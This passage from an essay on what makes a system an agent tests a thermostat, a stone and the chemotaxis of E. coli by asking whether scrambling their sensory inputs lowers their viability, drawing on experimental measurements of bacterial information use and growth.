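So far, success has meant keeping the room in range. If it means keeping the device intact, random readings do the thermostat no harm and may even help. In normal operation, the heater switches every second step on average, but with random readings it switches every fourth. If the switch wears out after a certain number of uses, a thermostat with random readings lasts twice as long.

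A change in the device could reverse this. If its circuits failed whenever the room reached 1, the thermostat would need accurate readings to stay intact. It would still lack closure of constraints, since nothing it does rebuilds its circuits. An observer can't create this need for accurate readings by redescribing an ordinary thermostat.

### The stone

A stone has no sensor, so the observer has to choose something to count as its input, and the obvious choice is a push. If the same number of pushes came at random times, the stone would be about as likely to be in one piece a year later, so it fails the test. There are several ways to get a better result for the stone, but each has a drawback.

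#### Giving it a goal

Abel and colleagues suggest that we could see a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who observes it that it is a rock. They ask what makes such goals meaningless. The second is meaningless because the rock can't fail at it. Anything the rock does is the behaviour of a rock, so the goal rules nothing out and doesn't help us predict what the rock will do.

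The goal of reaching the bottom of the hill is better because the stone can fail to get there. Suppose it rolls slowly into a hollow halfway down. An animal that wanted to reach the bottom would climb out and carry on, but the stone stays there. The observer can change the goal to reaching the lowest point the stone can get to without going uphill. This fits, but it only describes how slow stones roll, so it predicts nothing the observer couldn't already predict from the slope.

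#### Treating the slope as a reading

A more serious attempt changes the interface as well as the goal. Let the input be the direction of the slope under the stone, the action be the direction the stone moves, and success be being at the bottom after three steps. Suppose the stone starts three steps up a straight, even hillside and moves one step at a time, always downhill. It is then certain to succeed. If its "reading" of the slope were random, each step would be equally likely to go up or down, and its viability would fall from 100% to 12.5%, the chance of three downward steps in a row. This is a larger drop than the thermostat's. On this description, the stone follows a gradient to its goal much as a bacterium follows one to food.

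But nobody could carry out this experiment on a stone. Gravity and the ground push the stone downhill with no signal that an experimenter could falsify, so the only way to redirect it is to push it in a different direction or tilt the hill. A bacterium's sensing and propulsion are separate, so an experimenter can change the concentration around its receptors without pushing the cell.

This interface also makes too many things agents. An observer can describe anything that moves under a force as reading the force's direction and having the place where the force takes it as its goal. An observer who accepts the stone as an agent on this basis must also accept raindrops, smoke and compass needles, and "agent" then no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

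#### Waiting a very long time

A longer timescale can also improve the stone's score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert considered rocks over one year, when they hardly change. Suppose instead that we watch for 100,000 years. In this example, half the stones are limestone and half granite, half of each kind lie in wet places and half in dry ones, and only the limestone in wet places dissolves within that time.

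At the end of this period, a third of the surviving stones are limestone in dry places, a third are granite in dry places and a third are granite in wet places. All of them would survive another 100,000 years. If we first shuffled the stones among these places at random, one in nine would be limestone in a wet place and would dissolve. The survivors' match with their surroundings therefore raises the fraction that survives by 1/9, even though the stones began with no such match.

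This match arose because the badly placed stones disappeared, and no stone did anything to bring it about. Natural selection removes badly matched bacteria too, but a bacterium can also respond to its surroundings within its lifetime. An observer who counts the stones as agents on this evidence has to give up the requirement that an agent be the source of what it does.

### The bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims in "runs", which carry it forward, and "tumbles", which turn it in a new, largely random direction. Experiments that *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* describes found that an average run lasts about 1.15 seconds when there is no attractant, meaning a chemical that the cells swim towards. The bacterium can't steer directly. It climbs a gradient as follows:

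1. Receptors on its surface bind molecules of the attractant.
2. If the concentration is rising, enzymes attached to the receptors, called kinases, become less active.
3. The motors that turn the flagella then switch to tumbling less often.
4. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts upwards on average.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information this takes. They tracked cells swimming in gradients of an attractant. They held other cells still, raised or lowered the concentration around them by 10%, and recorded how the kinases responded. Keeping these cells still mattered because a swimming cell creates its own signal by moving through the gradient.

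A typical cell swam at 22.6 micrometres per second. Its average speed up the gradient was proportional to the steepness, and its rate of gaining information to the square of the steepness. These relations give the following values for the gentlest and steepest gradients in the experiment.

| | Gentlest gradient | Steepest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in concentration over 1 mm | 11% | 49% |
| Average speed up the gradient | 0.43 μm/s | 1.7 μm/s |
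| As a share of swimming speed | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Information gained | 0.002 bits/s | 0.035 bits/s |
| Time to climb 1 mm | 39 minutes | 10 minutes |

A cell would need 1 bit of information per run to determine whether it was heading up or down the gradient. Even in the steepest gradient it gets only about 0.04 bits, as much as it would get from a signal that indicated the right direction 62% of the time. Yet if its signals were scrambled, the cell would make no progress up the gradient on average.

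Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest climb that a given rate of information allows:

*v*<sub>d</sub>/*v*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *F* √(*I* ln 2 / (12*D*<sub>r</sub>))

Here *v*<sub>d</sub> is the average speed up the gradient, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the swimming speed, *I* is the information in bits per second, and *D*<sub>r</sub> measures how quickly a running cell strays off course. *F* depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to climb twice as fast. The bacteria reached about 66% of the maximum speed, so they use their limited information well.

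Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that *E. coli* cells encode about a hundredth of the information that the arrival of molecules at their surface would allow. Noise in the cells' own signalling causes the loss. The information available to a system is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses.

#### Hiding the response

The kinases take about 0.05 seconds to respond. On a timescale of 0.01 seconds, the cell moves about 0.2 micrometres, and nothing it senses in that time can affect where it ends up. An observer can also measure too late. The response to a sudden change in concentration fades with a time constant of about 10 seconds, so an observer who raised the concentration and checked the kinases a minute later would find almost no trace of the response.

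Merging runs and tumbles into a single action, "swimming", also removes the effect. In the model that Mattingly and colleagues use, sensing changes only how readily the cell switches from running to tumbling. If the observer doesn't distinguish the two, the recorded action never varies, so it can't carry any information about the signal. But an observer who also records the cells' positions will still see them drift regularly up the gradient towards the attractant. The single action can't explain this drift, which is a good reason to look for a finer interface.

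An observer can make the opposite mistake and find sensing where there is none. A cell that tumbles stops moving through the gradient, so the concentration around it stops changing. Its behaviour and its signal are therefore correlated even if it can't sense anything. Mattingly and colleagues therefore split the total information shared by the two into a part that flows from behaviour to signal and a part that flows from signal to behaviour, and only the second part shows that a cell is responding.

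#### Does sensing help it to survive?

Climbing a gradient doesn't necessarily help a bacterium survive. According to the speed-races paper, the selective advantage of chemotaxis, the ability to follow chemical gradients, was essentially unknown. Ni, Colin and colleagues (2019) then measured it in the laboratory in *Growth-rate dependent resource investment in bacterial motile behavior quantitatively follows potential benefit*. They grew normal *E. coli* together with a mutant that can swim but can't follow gradients, starting with equal numbers. The two strains carried different fluorescent labels so that the researchers could count them separately.

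In an unstirred culture with ribose, a sugar on which *E. coli* grows slowly, the normal cells grew almost twice as fast as the mutants. Nobody had put a gradient there. The bacteria apparently made their own as they consumed the sugar, released other nutrients and sank. Three other results show how much depends on the conditions:

- On glucose, a better food, the normal cells had no significant advantage.
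- Strong mixing, which destroys gradients, removed the advantage completely.
- When each strain grew by itself on ribose, the normal cells did no better, and the mutants ended up slightly denser.

The mutation is an imperfect way to scramble information because it removes a protein that carries the signal to the motors, and without that protein the cells also can't tumble. But the two strains did equally well under strong mixing, so the mutation itself does little harm. The difference on ribose must come mostly from the ability to follow gradients.

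Stirring the flask or changing the sugar changes the physical conditions, whereas two observers can apply different viability criteria to the same flask. If viability means growing as fast as possible, the bacterium passes the test on ribose, since mutants that can't follow gradients grow about half as fast. If it means continuing to grow at all, the bacterium fails, because the mutants kept growing too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a bacterium as following gradients to find food and so maintaining its own existence. That is probably right where food is scarce and far away, but these experiments show a competitive advantage and did not test whether the mutants would starve.

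The boundary matters for a similar reason. The normal cells gained by reaching nutrients before the mutants did, so sensing helps if the system is a single cell. But it made no difference to how well a whole culture of one strain grew on ribose, because cells that can't follow gradients eventually use up the same food.

Swimming also takes a lot of resources. Lisevich, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of swimming and its fitness cost determine strategies of bacterial investment*, estimate that building the swimming apparatus takes 2 to 8% of the cell's protein. They confirmed that following gradients helps more on a poor food, succinate, than on glucose. According to *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, this use of resources can significantly slow growth where swimming brings no advantage, as in a well-stirred liquid. Ni and colleagues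 found that *E. coli* builds more of the apparatus on poor foods even when there are no gradients to follow, and suggest that it does so in advance of need. An observer who watched only a stirred flask would see the bacterium put resources into swimming for no benefit, and would need to know about other habitats to explain this.

### Small adjustments and contrived ones

A fair way to check whether a choice is contrived is to apply it to other systems, rather than to ask whether we like its verdict. If nearly every system gets the same verdict, we learn nothing about the particular system from it. A timescale shorter than a system's reaction time makes the bacterium fail, but it also makes people fail. Merging all of a system's actions into one has the same effect. Treating forces as readings, and the places they lead to as goals, makes nearly everything pass.

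Careful people do make other choices. A heating engineer cares about the room, while someone writing the thermostat's guarantee cares about the device. One biologist may ask how fast a strain grows compared with its rivals, and another whether it grows at all. Two observers who use different standards like these can reach different verdicts without either being mistaken.

Small changes to the interface or viability criterion can change whether the thermostat and the bacterium count as agents. The thermostat counts only if success is defined as the condition of something outside it. For the bacterium, the cell's own growth is enough, and that growth also rebuilds the parts it uses to sense and swim. The stone counts only if the interface and the goal are both changed, in a way that would also make smoke count as an agent.

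The table below starts with one description of each system and then changes one choice at a time, except in one row, which changes two. For the bacterium, the mutation stands in for scrambling. "Passes" means the system's viability depends on how it responds to its surroundings.

| System and description | Viability after scrambling | Verdict | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat:** five readings, room between 2 and 4, long run | 43%, down from 100% | Passes | Starting point |
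| Sensor with two readings | 60%, down from 100% | Passes | Small |
| Device intact | Unchanged, or better | Fails | Small |
| One step | Unchanged | Fails | Contrived |
| **Stone:** pushes as readings, stone intact, one year | Almost unchanged | Fails | Starting point |
| Slope as a reading | Almost unchanged | Fails | Contrived |
| Reaching the bottom | Almost unchanged | Fails | Small |
| Slope as a reading and reaching the bottom, three steps | 12.5%, down from 100% | Passes | Contrived |
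| 100,000 years, after the badly placed stones have dissolved | 89%, down from 100% | Fails, because the stone does nothing to create the match | Small for a geologist |
| **Bacterium:** runs and tumbles distinct, growth rate beside a rival on ribose, several days | About half the growth rate | Passes | Starting point |
| Runs and tumbles merged | No effect that the recorded action could explain | Fails | Contrived |
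| Growing at all | Still growing | Fails | Small |
| 0.01 seconds | Unchanged | Fails | Contrived |
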